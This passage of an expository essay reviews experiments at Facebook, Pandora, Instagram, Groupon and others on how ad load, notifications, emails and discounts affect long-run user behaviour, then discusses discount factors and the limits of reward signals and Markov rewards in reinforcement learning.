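Researchers have also tested Facebook ads without the company's help. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,810 American users who installed an extension in their desktop browser. For one group, the extension hid most ads, which cut the ad load by 82%. Over six weeks, these users spent about 6% more time on Facebook than their control group. The increase was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis, but it was in two others that reduced the influence of extreme users. The effect was still small after 19 weeks.

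### Bad ads and useful ads

Another group in the same experiment saw as many ads as before, but the extension replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads meant for other people. A matching control group went through the same technical process and kept its own ads. The less relevant ads got fewer clicks right away. Time on Facebook showed no clear change in the first six weeks, but over the full 19 weeks it was 13% lower.

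Making the ads worse therefore changed behaviour more than removing most of them. The most likely explanation is that the usual ads were only a mild nuisance, or even useful to some people, while irrelevant ones gradually made the feed less worth opening. The delay suggests that people needed several weeks to learn this. These results support Google's finding about quality and extend it from clicks on ads to use of the whole service. The estimate is less certain than the Pandora one because the groups were much smaller and up to half of the participants had dropped out by the end, though at similar rates in every group.

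In an experiment on a widely used American search engine, people used the engine more when it showed them more ads. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed the behaviour of 3.3 million users over two months. One group saw the usual pages. For the other, the engine raised the quality score that an ad needed to appear among the main results, which moved 17% of those ads to the side of the page, as Kinni (2024) explains in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*.

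Users who saw the usual, more prominent ads made 2.47% more searches. People may search more when the results are poor, as Kohavi and Longbotham warn, but these users also began more separate search sessions, and the difference persisted after the experiment ended. It was larger among people who had previously looked for a rival search engine and could presumably have left most easily. Sahni and Zhang measured use and inferred from it that people preferred the page with more ads, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as higher satisfaction.

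Their explanation is that search engines are slow to recognise good new websites, partly because they judge a site by how many others link to it. The owner of a new site can buy an ad and appear immediately. The newest tenth of websites gained 10% more traffic from the more prominent ads. Users also benefited more from the ads in searches where people had rarely clicked on the ordinary results, so an ad could add more.

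### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People and duration | Change in advertising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search (Hohnhold and colleagues) | Browsers, usually about 3 months per study | Number and ranking of ads | Clicks per ad rose or fell with ad quality |
| Pandora (Goli and colleagues) | 35 million, 21 months | One more ad per hour, about 28% more | 2.1% less listening |
| LinkedIn (Yan and colleagues) | About 1 million for each gap, 3 months | Ads closer together or further apart | Small learned change in clicks per ad |
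| Facebook holdout (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | About 53,000 surveyed, up to 9 years | Usual ads instead of almost none | Same valuation, 9.4% less time |
| Facebook extension, ads hidden (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | 827, including controls, 19 weeks | 82% lower ad load | 6% more time in the first 6 weeks, not significant |
| Facebook extension, ads replaced (same study) | 983, including controls, 19 weeks | Same number of ads, less relevant | 13% less time over 19 weeks |
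| Search engine (Sahni and Zhang) | 3.3 million, 2 months | 20% more ads among the main results | 2.47% more searches |

The Pandora and Facebook results are much closer than they seem. Pandora's long-run elasticity of −0.07 means that 10% more ads reduce listening by 0.7%. The ad-hiding experiment on Facebook gives the same figure for time spent, or about 1.6% under a different statistical method, and Goodman and colleagues estimate 0.9% for Facebook. Goli and colleagues stress that the loss was three times what a short test would have found, while the Facebook researchers stress, also correctly, that it was small relative to the change in advertising.

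When Yan and colleagues call the long-term effect at LinkedIn small, they mean the part that comes from users learning, over and above the immediate effect. Doubling the number of ads changes clicks and revenue immediately, whether or not anyone learns anything, so the learned part looks small by comparison. More audio ads don't automatically change how often people open Pandora, so nearly all of that response has to come from people noticing the ads and changing their habits.

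A firm can also reach opposite decisions about advertising depending on whether it measures clicks or time. Judged by time alone, most of these platforms could show more ads and earn more. But suppose a platform that is paid by the click shows 10% more ads and loses 0.7% of its use. An 8.5% fall in clicks per ad would then cancel the gain. Google's cut in mobile ads therefore makes sense even if hardly anyone had stopped searching, because users who stay but no longer look at ads bring in little revenue.

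How users respond to ads also depends on what they came for. Someone searching for a plumber may be glad to see a plumber's ad, while someone listening to music rarely wants an interruption. This helps to explain how two search experiments could have conflicting results. Google cut ads on small phone screens, where each one takes up a lot of the page, and reported that users responded well. The other search engine moved ads into a side column, a much smaller change from a different starting point. Neither result supports a general rule that search engines show too many ads or too few.

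How easily users can leave probably also matters, though the evidence for this is thinner. People's friends are on Facebook, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little sign that changes in its ads moved users to or from competing platforms. Readers of a personal website have no such reason to stay. Gwern randomly switched banner ads on and off on one such site, in two-day blocks over 288 days in 2017, and estimated that showing them to every visitor would cut traffic by 14%. The ads earned about $30 a month, and Gwern removed them. The test covered only one site, and some visitors saw ads on the wrong days because of time zones. The size of the effect is also surprising, because a dislike that builds up over months would carry over into the days without ads and hardly show in such a test.

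Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues may have underestimated the losses on Facebook because they recruited people through Facebook ads, which excluded anyone using an ad blocker and favoured people who respond to ads. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary ads on their phones. Facebook shows some people more ads than others, and the participants whom the researchers predicted to be most sensitive to ads already saw fewer. Increasing ads equally for everyone might therefore drive away more people than these averages suggest.

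Experiments on a small part of a social network also miss how ads shown to one user affect that user's friends. If ads make one person post less, that person's friends have less to read and may visit less too. Nearly all the friends of Facebook's ad-free users see ads, so comparing ad-free users with other users doesn't capture this effect. Goodman and colleagues mention it as one possible reason why Facebook doesn't show more ads even though individual users react so little.

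Several of these tests were too short to establish the long-run effect. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to finish adjusting, the replaced ads on Facebook had no clear effect on time spent there for six weeks, and LinkedIn's members were still changing after three months. But longer tests don't always find a larger loss. The effect of hiding Facebook's ads, for example, was stable over time. Observational studies, even long ones, can't replace randomised ones either. Goli and colleagues contrast their results with Wilbur's 2008 study of television, which used ordinary viewing records and put the elasticity at about 2.5, more than thirty times Pandora's. When they applied observational methods to Pandora's data, the estimates were often badly wrong, and some implied that more ads would reduce the number of paid subscriptions.

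## What happens to customers who are sent more messages and discounts?

Emails and notifications, unlike advertisements in a feed, reach people who haven't opened the app, and some of them open it as a result. A firm that sends fewer messages therefore loses some visits immediately. Any gain comes later, if people give more attention to the remaining messages or return without a prompt. Similarly, discounts bring extra sales during the offer, but any change in buying habits takes months to show.

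### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

Facebook tested what happens when users get only a few notifications, as five staff members described in "Notifications: why less is more", a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). At first these users visited Facebook less. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually visit more, so it kept the test running for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end the users with fewer notifications were using Facebook more. The team's explanation was that people who were interrupted less opened the app more often of their own accord.

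The effect at Facebook reversed over time, which most of the specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted did not consider common. Twitter's daily use rose over 33 days of sending every notification, but Facebook's early results pointed the same way, so the rise may not have lasted.

The quoted account doesn't give the number of people in the test, the size of the early loss or the final gain, or the month in which the loss became a gain. A firm would need those figures to decide whether the wait was worthwhile. When Facebook cut the number of notifications, it kept the most relevant ones, such as those it predicted users would rate five out of five in a survey. A random cut of the same size might have had a different result.

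Facebook's software now takes some account of whether notifications annoy people. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, it predicts how likely each person is to turn off push notifications, using signals such as how many notifications the person has clicked.

### Counting only the visits a notification causes

Instagram, which Meta also owns, found a way to send fewer notifications without waiting a year. Meta engineers describe how Instagram chose who should get a daily digest of friends' stories, which are short-lived posts. Its software used to predict how likely each user was to click and drop notifications with a low score. Click rates rose, but many of the notifications went to very active users who would have seen the stories anyway, like the always-buyers who would buy without an email.

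The engineers replaced the click prediction with an estimate of what the notification adds:

added value = chance the user is active if notified − chance the user is active if not notified

Suppose Ana clicks on 60% of her notifications, but would use Instagram on 95% of days without them and 96% with them. Ben clicks on only 10%, but the notifications raise his active days from 20% to 27%. A click model prefers Ana, although a notification is seven times as useful for bringing back Ben. (The figures are invented.)

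Nobody can observe the same user both with and without a notification, so Instagram randomly dropped half of the eligible notifications and trained a model to estimate the difference each one makes. To keep the volume steady, the software converts each estimate into a rank between 0 and 1 and sends only the notifications ranked above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.6, for example, it sends the top 40%.

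Meta reports that the new model sent substantially fewer notifications than the click model with no decline in engagement, but gives no figures. The method removes messages that have no effect, which is easier than identifying those that help now but do harm later. It is still trained on whether the user becomes active after each notification. If a notification brings a user back today but makes them a little more likely to ignore the next twenty, the training signal captures only the first effect.

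In 2025, Meta described a further change, meant to stop Instagram from sending notification after notification about the same friend or the same kind of post. The software multiplies a notification's usual score by a penalty for each way in which it resembles recent ones:

final score = usual score × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification is too similar in one respect, such as its author, and 0 if not. Each w is the size of the penalty, between 0 and 1. With invented penalties of 0.4 for a repeated author and 0.3 for a repeated type of post, another story from the same friend keeps 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of its score. A notification about someone else can then rank higher even if its original score was lower. If no notification scores high enough, Instagram sends none.

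Meta says that this significantly reduced daily notifications and raised the click rate. But the click rate usually rises when a sender drops its weakest messages, even if nobody has become more attentive. Meta warns that repetitive notifications may lead people to disable them, but doesn't report whether fewer people did.

Yan reports that when Pinterest set a notification limit for each user, notification volume fell by 6–24%, while click rates rose by 11–31% and measures of activity on the site rose by 1–3%. The rise in site activity is better evidence than the rise in click rates, because it isn't calculated per notification sent. Twitter later set limits using a model trained on what users did two months afterwards, reasoning that people who respond to frequent notifications at first may become desensitised. Daily users rose by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android phones, and the number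 of people willing to receive notifications didn't fall significantly.

### Groupon's decision to stop "spamming"

Groupon, which sells discounted local offers, made a much larger cut. Martín Rodés, its vice-president for revenue and customer marketing, says the company had made up for irrelevant messages by sending more, which made the average message even less relevant. Its recommendation software followed fixed rules that favoured Groupon's margin on a deal over the customer's interest in it.

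Martín Rodés decided to cut the number of messages Groupon sent, with "no soft landing, no parallel test, no fallback campaign" in case sales collapsed. The cut was meant to prove that Groupon could earn more by choosing messages better, and to free money for new software, since sending messages also costs money. Colleagues objected that fewer messages would mean less revenue. Martín Rodés replied that Groupon was gaining short-term revenue by reducing long-term retention, and would keep losing customers until it stopped.

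In the article's only randomised test, Groupon compared its existing message volume in the UK with fewer, better-chosen messages for 47 days. The group that got fewer messages produced more gross profit per message and had higher click rates on emails and notifications.

Profit per message can rise while total profit falls. Suppose a firm sends ten messages. The best four earn 3 cents each and the other six earn 1 cent each, for a total of 18 cents, or 1.8 cents per message. If the firm sends only the best four, profit per message rises by two-thirds to 3 cents, but total profit falls by a third to 12 cents. Martín Rodés doesn't give the total profit for each UK group or the size of the cut in messages, so the test doesn't establish that sending less was more profitable. The test's 47 days were also too short to show much of the long-term gain on which the argument rests.

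The rest of the evidence compares Groupon before and after April 2025, when it cut messages to new subscribers by over 80% in their first weeks, in every country. Martín Rodés reports that unsubscribe rates fell and revenue held. Among those who did unsubscribe, the median time before leaving rose by roughly 50%. This is encouraging, but people who get fewer emails also have fewer occasions to unsubscribe. If the 80% cut had applied for as long as these people stayed, they would have left after about 30% as many messages as before (0.2 × 1.5), and Groupon would have had fewer opportunities to sell to them even though they stayed longer.

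Groupon's total email volume later fell by 66% in a year, and Martín Rodés says the channel still grew. For profit from email to stay level after that cut, each remaining email would have to earn about 2.9 times as much on average. That is possible, but Groupon was also moving 13 countries to a new customer-data system, rebuilding its messages to new subscribers and introducing new app technology, and in 2025 the whole company returned to growth for the first time in a decade. Any of these could have increased sales through email. Without a group that kept receiving the old volume, nobody can separate their effects from the effect of sending fewer emails.

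The article also says that cutting volume "hurts revenue in the quarter you do it", which seems inconsistent with the claim that revenue held steady when new subscribers got fewer messages. Groupon plans to cut volume by another 20% in each of the next two years. It could settle much of the question by keeping a small random group at the current volume.

### Two emails that kept customers

An experiment at an American car-wash chain found that extra emails improved retention. The chain's subscribers pay a monthly fee for unlimited washes, and a radio tag on the windscreen records every visit. Wang, Lu and Shi (2022), in *Does Customer Email Engagement Improve Profitability?*, followed 4,077 new subscribers. All had received two emails in the month before the experiment. The treatment group then got two more, 15 days apart, and the control group got none. Neither group received any more emails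 over the next four months.

Five months after the experiment began, the extra emails had made subscribers 7.4% more likely to still be paying. Over the whole period, the emails reduced the odds of leaving (the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying) by 26.3%. Subscribers who stayed also visited 7.0% more often. Visits rose after each email and then fell back, and the researchers found signs of fatigue after the second email. Some of the increase lasted after the emails stopped, which the researchers tentatively attribute to habit.

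Although software assigned the emails at random, 53% of customers on the cheapest plan got them, compared with 64% on the two more expensive plans. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The researchers adjusted for each customer's plan when they estimated retention, which should deal with the most obvious problem, but something may have interfered with the assignment.

Better retention didn't always mean more profit, because each wash costs the chain money while the monthly fee stays the same. Wang and colleagues calculate that the emails made money on customers on the most expensive plan and on middle-plan customers who seldom came. The emails lost money on everyone on the cheapest plan and on middle-plan customers who came often. The researchers estimate that emailing only the profitable groups could raise the chain's profit by 17.8%, though they didn't test this policy. It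 would be less useful to customers, because some who would have used the reminders wouldn't get them.

### Catalogues chosen with the future in mind

Mail-order firms had to decide which customers to contact long before email. They usually posted a catalogue to anyone likely enough to order from it to cover the cost of printing and postage. In *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006) built a system that also counted later orders, and tested it at a women's clothing company.

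They described each customer by 13 measurements, such as the time since the last order and the number of recent catalogues, and sorted active customers into 500 groups, or states. For each state, six years of records showed the average profit after the company sent a catalogue and after it didn't, and which state customers moved to next. The value of a state is then the best available total:

value of state = profit now + discounted value of the next state

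The system calculates this total for mailing and for not mailing, then chooses the option with the larger total. A catalogue that loses money today can be worth sending if it moves the customer into a state in which people buy more.

Giving future profit more weight led to more catalogues being sent. The company was mailing 59% of its active customers each time. With future profit discounted at 15% a month, which leaves little weight on anything beyond a few months, the best policy was to mail 21%. At 0.87% a month, or about 10% a year, it was to mail 76%. In the model, much of a catalogue's benefit came from orders placed months later, so a policy focused on short-term profit would have sent too few.

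The field test covered 60,000 customers and 12 mailings over six months, with future profit discounted at 3% a month. The researchers divided customers into three groups by expected future profit: less than about $24, $24 to $71, and more than $71. In each group, some customers were mailed under the new system and the rest under the company's existing policy. The table compares the two.

| Customers | Profit during the test | Estimated future value at the end | Total |
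|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | −96% | +27% | +7% |
| Moderate value | 0% | +14% | +10% |
| High value | −26% | −15% | −16% |

Low-value customers got more catalogues, and the extra cost wiped out almost all the profit from them during the six-month test. A manager looking only at that period would have cancelled the system. The total is positive only because it includes estimated future value, which comes from the researchers' own model. They had no data on what these customers spent after the test.

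The system confidently recommended sending high-value customers fewer catalogues, and the company lost money when it did so. The company's records contained little information about what happens when such customers don't get a catalogue, because it had mailed them more than 85% of the time and nearly all the exceptions fell on nine of the 108 mailing dates. In the last four weeks of the test, however, high-value customers got 20% fewer catalogues than the control group and still brought in over 2% more gross profit, before mailing costs. They may have been adjusting, as Facebook's users did, but the test ended too soon to tell. The company chose to keep its old policy for its best customers and was keen to use the new one for the others.

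*Optimal Mailing of Catalogs* (Gönül and Shi, 1998), which modelled a company that sold household goods, had instead recommended not mailing recent buyers, because they were likely to buy again anyway, and spending the money on people who hadn't bought for some time. Instagram later applied the same reasoning to its most active users. Gönül and Shi predicted that their policy would raise profits but did not try it on customers.

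### Deep discounts for old and new customers

*Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers* (Anderson and Simester, 2004) examined discounts at another mail-order company, where customers rarely bought the same product twice, as with books or software. In three experiments, the company sent randomly chosen households one of two versions of a catalogue, which offered either about 30% or about 60% off the same selected products. People who bought from either version then received identical catalogues for about two years.

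| Experiment | Bought from the catalogue (30% off → 60% off) | Items each buyer bought later (30% off → 60% off) |
|---|---|---|
| Established customers | 2.02% → 3.19% | 7.67 → 6.89 |
| New customers, first test | 0.20% → 0.38% | 1.59 → 1.82 |
| New customers, second test | 0.23% → 0.40% | 0.99 → 1.33 |

The deeper discount brought in more buyers in all three experiments. Established customers who bought at the deeper discount spent about 20% less in later orders than those who bought at the smaller one ($585 each against $734), because they bought about 10% fewer items and chose cheaper ones. New customers who bought at the deeper discount later bought more items than those who bought at the smaller one, though the evidence for this was less clear in the first test of new customers than in the second.

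Part of the fall among established customers came from buying early. They bought more items from the discounted catalogue itself, and the total number of items per buyer over the whole period was about the same in both groups. But stocking up doesn't explain the whole fall, because those who had bought at the deeper discount were still buying 8% fewer items after the first year.

Another part of the explanation is that the 60% discount persuaded less committed customers to order, although the households that received each version were alike. Buyers at the 60% discount had placed an average of 4.66 orders before the experiment, compared with 5.58 among buyers at the smaller discount, and would probably have bought less later whatever the price. Comparing only those who bought therefore exaggerates the harm. The company could still have gained overall, because the deeper discount attracted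 over 50% more buyers. Anderson and Simester conclude that short-term sales overstate the benefit of offering established customers a deep discount, which is a weaker claim than saying that the discount loses money.

This problem makes the result for new customers more convincing, because a very low price is likely to attract people less interested in the company's products, yet the new customers bought more afterwards. The most likely reason is that a first purchase lets people find out whether they like the products. Established customers already know, so they learn less from buying at a discount. Anderson and Simester also found evidence that deep discounts made customers more sensitive to later deals, which gives some support to Kunchala's claim that loyal customers learn to wait for the next offer.

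### Why more messages help some firms and hurt others

Groupon and the car-wash chain both changed what new subscribers received, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the difference probably comes from how many messages each was sending at the start, because a first reminder can help people who have forgotten something, but they seldom need a thirtieth. The car-wash chain compared two emails a month with none. Groupon doesn't disclose its old volume, but if it had been sending one message a day, an 80% cut would still have left six a month, three times as many as the car-wash customers got.

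How much customers were already being sent can't be the whole explanation. The clothing company already sent its best customers most of its catalogues, and it lost money when it sent fewer. Yet Anderson, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2009) found in a separate field experiment, reported in *Dynamics of Retail Advertising*, that more advertising could reduce later sales to a retailer's best customers. They think advertising can win customers from a rival, which adds sales, or persuade customers to buy sooner, which only moves sales forward. A firm's best customers probably buy little from rivals, so the second effect is likely to matter more for them. Together, these results don't support a general rule about whether to send loyal customers more or less.

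The same message can also suit one recipient and annoy another. Yan describes a health app whose general tips encouraged ordinary users to record their sleep and mood. The tips led the most active users to record less, but these users recorded more when the app sent them findings from their own records. Age can matter too. The Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications* assigned some people to receive alerts from CNN or BuzzFeed News. Of those aged 50 or over, 37% said they were very likely to keep the alerts, compared with 17% of those under 30. If a news company sent everyone the same number of alerts, younger readers could learn to switch them off even if older readers were pleased with them.

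Whether a customer is new matters more clearly for discounts than for messages. A discount can persuade a new customer to try something, while an established customer may get a lower price on something they would have bought anyway. New subscribers to a mailing list are still learning what the sender's messages are worth, so the first few can help or harm more than usual, depending on what they contain. Facebook and Groupon both changed relevance and volume together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A firm could test the effect of volume by randomly varying the number of messages while choosing them in the same way. It could do this separately for new and established customers, and track total profit and retention for at least a year.

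## Why can a reward signal not decide by itself what the future is worth?

A year-long test can show a firm how its customers behave over a year. It can't show how much the firm should care about next year's sales compared with this week's. People who argue that a reward signal can't settle the value of the future often run this point together with three others, so that they are really making four claims:

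- The signal contains only what has already happened, so later consequences can enter only through a prediction.
- Someone has to choose the discount factor.
- Past data contain little about policies that a firm has never tried, or about a market that has since changed.
- Some outcomes matter in ways that nobody has yet described.

All four are true, but they call for different remedies, and some are less serious than they sound.

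### Predicting what hasn't happened yet

A shop that sends an email on Monday can count that week's sales and unsubscribes by Sunday, but it cannot yet know which subscribers will lose interest later. Its software needs a forecast to account for that loss of interest when choosing the email.

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions lead to the highest return, routinely makes such forecasts. It learns a value for each situation, as the catalogue system at the women's clothing company did. It could learn from the records of people who subscribed two years ago that those who stopped opening emails rarely bought again. It could then treat a fall in opens as a loss long before sales fell.

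Managers don't have next year's sales figures either, so the gap in the signal is not in itself a reason to prefer a human decision. But the long-term part of a score is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. For example, the catalogue system's apparent gain from low-value customers depended on its own estimate of their later spending.

### Choosing the discount factor

In the earlier email example, one email a week earned 5 cents per subscriber with 0.2% leaving, and three earned 12 cents with 1% leaving. With a weekly discount factor of γ, the value of a subscriber is:

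weekly revenue ÷ (1 − γ × share who stay each week)

One email: 5 ÷ (1 − 0.998γ)

Three emails: 12 ÷ (1 − 0.99γ)

The two are equal when 7.026γ = 7, so γ is about 0.9963. At that factor, $100 now is worth the same as about $121 in a year, an annual discount rate of roughly 21%.

| Annual discount rate | Weekly factor | One email a week | Three emails a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $25.00 | $12.00 |
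| 10% | 0.9982 | $13.06 | $10.16 |
| 21% | 0.9963 | $8.78 | $8.78 |
| 40% | 0.9936 | $5.93 | $7.32 |

An owner who would wait a year for $110 instead of taking $100 now should send one email. An owner who would wait only for $140 or more should send three. Both accept the same figures for sales and departures, so neither is mistaken about customers. Real firms use discount rates on both sides of the threshold. One calculation for the catalogue system used a rate of about 10% a year, and the system's field test used 3% a month, which compounds to about 43% a year.

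Better data can move the threshold or make the choice of discount rate irrelevant. If 0.8% instead of 1% of subscribers left each week under three emails, the threshold would fall to about 13% a year, and if 1.2% left, it would rise to about 31%. If fewer than 0.48% left each week, three emails would be better at every discount rate. But when the threshold falls within the range of rates that reasonable owners might choose, response data cannot determine which rate to use.

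Finance offers a partial answer. A firm that borrows at 8% can discount its future revenue at 8%, and many firms do something like this. But that rate comes from lenders and can't be inferred from customers' clicks. It may also be wrong for a shop that will run out of cash in six months and so has good reason to take the 12 cents. And no lender quotes a rate for discounting the user's own benefit, so a firm that counts this benefit as part of future value has to choose the rate itself.

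### Policies that nobody has tried

The clothing company's records contained too few cases of not mailing its best customers to guide the catalogue system. Six more years of mailing almost everyone would hardly have helped, because they would have added very few such cases.

A firm can often get the missing evidence by testing the policy on a random group, as Instagram did when it dropped some notifications at random. Such a trial may reduce sales, and slow effects take months to appear, but these are practical obstacles.

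A changed market is harder to deal with, because a trial run this year can't measure the effect of a competitor that opens next year. A manager who has heard about the competitor has information that the software lacks, and can reasonably act on it. This advantage would shrink if someone gave the software the same news in a form it could use.

### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates two parts of decision-making that people usually do together: prediction, which estimates what situation the decision-maker is in, and judgement, which works out what each action would be worth in that situation. Economists write the payoff of an action x in a situation θ as u(x, θ). Data can narrow down θ, but standard decision theory assumes that the decision-maker already knows u.

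Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose that approving a legitimate payment earns $3, approving a fraudulent one loses $200 and refusing a fraudulent one costs nothing. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which costs the bank C. If p is the probability of fraud, the bank should approve when

(1 − p) × (3 + C) > 200p

If C is $20, the bank should approve any payment with less than about a 10% chance of fraud. If C is $1, the limit falls to 2%. A payment with a 5% chance of fraud therefore goes through in one case and not in the other, although the prediction is the same. (The figures are invented.)

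In *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) call the work of setting such payoffs "reward function engineering". They expect it to become more valuable as machines get better at prediction.

A single figure for C mixes prediction with judgement. The bank can forecast from its records how many wrongly refused customers will close their accounts. But how much it should care about embarrassing a customer at the till is a judgement that the records can't settle.

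The model in the 2019 chapter shows how prediction can be useless without judgement. Imagine a shop that can send its usual newsletter, worth 10 points, or a special offer. It has two equally common kinds of customer. For each kind, the offer is worth either 20 points or nothing, and the manager hasn't worked out which but puts the chance of 20 at 40%. Each week of thought has a 50% chance of settling the matter for one kind of customer, and each week of delay cuts the payoff by 10%. Thinking about one kind of customer therefore leaves the shop with this fraction of the eventual payoff:

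λ ÷ (1 − (1 − λ)δ) = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91

Here λ is the chance of success in a week and δ is the discount factor for a week's delay.

| The shop has | What it does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Sends the newsletter, because the offer is worth only 8 on average | 10 |
| Prediction only | Knows each customer's kind but not which kind should get the offer, so still sends the newsletter | 10 |
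| Judgement only | Thinks about one kind, then sends everyone the offer if it suits that kind | 10.5 |
| Both | Identifies the customer's kind, thinks about that kind and chooses accordingly | 12.7 |

Judgement isn't always worth the time it takes. If each week of thought had only a 10% chance of success, the payoff with both would fall to 7.4, and the shop should send the newsletter without thinking about it first.

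Agrawal and colleagues also offer what they describe as speculation about when a firm can write its judgements into software beforehand. Situations that arise constantly are worth thinking through once and coding. A shop can decide in advance, for example, what to send people who haven't opened an email for a month. When software recognises a situation that arises only occasionally, such as a customer whose last two parcels went missing, a person decides what to do. In the rarest situations, nobody knows a better response than the default, which a machine can apply as well as a person can. Over time, a firm can study its case-by-case decisions and turn some of them into code.

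This scheme sorts situations by how often they occur and treats their stakes as equal. A faulty product that injures people is rare, but a shop that kept sending its default emails after such injuries could do itself lasting damage. Rare, high-stakes situations are therefore worth planning for, or at least referring to someone.

In a related paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that people exercise judgement when they can't describe an objective well enough to code it. They also show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

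The claim that only people can judge is an assumption of this work, not a finding. Engineers can train a model on people's past choices to predict how they would value a new outcome. The prediction still depends on somebody having made those choices and on somebody deciding whose choices to use, but a person needn't be present each time the software applies a judgement.

### Is maximising reward enough?

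A reinforcement-learning researcher could object that most of this problem is already solved. With a discount factor close to 1, the software is designed to maximise long-run return and learns which actions reduce later sales. Silver and colleagues went further in 2021 with their hypothesis that reward is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the idea that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward.

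Reward-driven software need not be short-sighted, but that doesn't help the shop choose its emails. One copy of the software could maximise revenue discounted at 10% a year, and another could maximise revenue discounted at 40%. Both would be maximising reward, but they would send different numbers of emails, however intelligent they were.

There is also some doubt about whether a reward can express every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that it can. His reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single stream of numbers. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what has to be true of someone's preferences for this to hold, given some assumptions about how to compare policies. There are five conditions:

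- **Completeness:** for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B still does so after mixing each with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event before two different futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ.

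Preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a reward r and a discount factor γ such that

value of an event and the future after it = r(event) + γ(event) × value of that future

A reward that depends only on the latest event is a Markov reward. The discount factor can differ between events and comes from the person's preferences, so the theorem supports the claim that someone has to choose it. The discount factor is part of the goal, and studying how customers respond won't reveal it.

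Real preferences don't always meet these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent goals whose values can't be compared or have no common measure. A publisher might be unable to say how much revenue it would give up to spare its readers an hour of aimless scrolling. Any reward has to assign relative weights to revenue and readers' time, and leaving out readers' time gives it a weight of zero.

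Many guardrails are limits on averages, and such limits can also break the conditions. Suppose that the shop wants to maximise revenue while losing no more than 0.8% of its subscribers a week, and that people who get no emails never leave.

| Plan | Weekly revenue per subscriber | Leave each week |
|---|---|---|
| One email to everyone | 5 cents | 0.2% |
| Three emails to everyone | 12 cents | 1% (over the limit) |
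| One email to a random half, none to the rest | 2.5 cents | 0.1% |
| Three emails to a random half, none to the rest | 6 cents | 0.5% |

The shop prefers one email to three when everyone gets the same number, but prefers three when half the list gets none. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can rank all four plans as the shop does. Adding a penalty for each lost subscriber doesn't help, because a penalty large enough to rule out three emails for everyone would also rule them out for half the list. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that such limits can break both independence and continuity. Engineers can still make the software obey the limit by imposing it separately from the reward.

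### Goals that need a memory

A reward can be written to produce any fixed way of behaving. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains, it only has to give +1 for the prescribed action in each situation and −1 for anything else. But someone has to decide what to do in every situation before they can write such a reward.

Trouble starts when several ways of behaving are acceptable. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some goals of this kind have no Markov reward. Suppose the shop wants each customer to get a discount by email or in the app, but not both. Let e be the extra score for offering it by email and a the extra score for offering it in the app. The possible scores are:

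- email only: e
- app only: a
- both: e + a
- neither: 0

The two acceptable plans tie only if e equals a. If their shared value is positive, offering both discounts scores higher. If it is negative, offering neither scores higher. If it is zero, all four plans tie.

Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also proved that changing the discount factor doesn't always help, and they gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists.

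The shop can easily solve its problem by recording whether a customer has already had the discount. The software can then earn a point for the first offer and lose one for the second. Bowling and colleagues note that a fuller record like this also lets a reward signal express some goals that involve avoiding risk.

A record doesn't help with deliberate randomness. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only best policy. For the same reason, a firm that wants its software to keep treating some customers at random, so that it can go on learning, has to add the randomness as a separate rule.

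Abel and colleagues also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This seems relevant to changing markets, because a designer needs to know where the system will operate. The result is about what a reward can express and would hold even if the designer had perfect data on every environment, so it doesn't show how much we can learn from past data about an untried policy.

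### Combining short and long horizons

A firm usually has several objectives, and they may have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the difficulty with someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day's play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 a day. A day's work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives together gives:

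| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation tomorrow gives the same result, so the person plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. A firm that adds a sales team's short-term score to a subscription team's long-term score could likewise keep putting off a cut in emails until next month.

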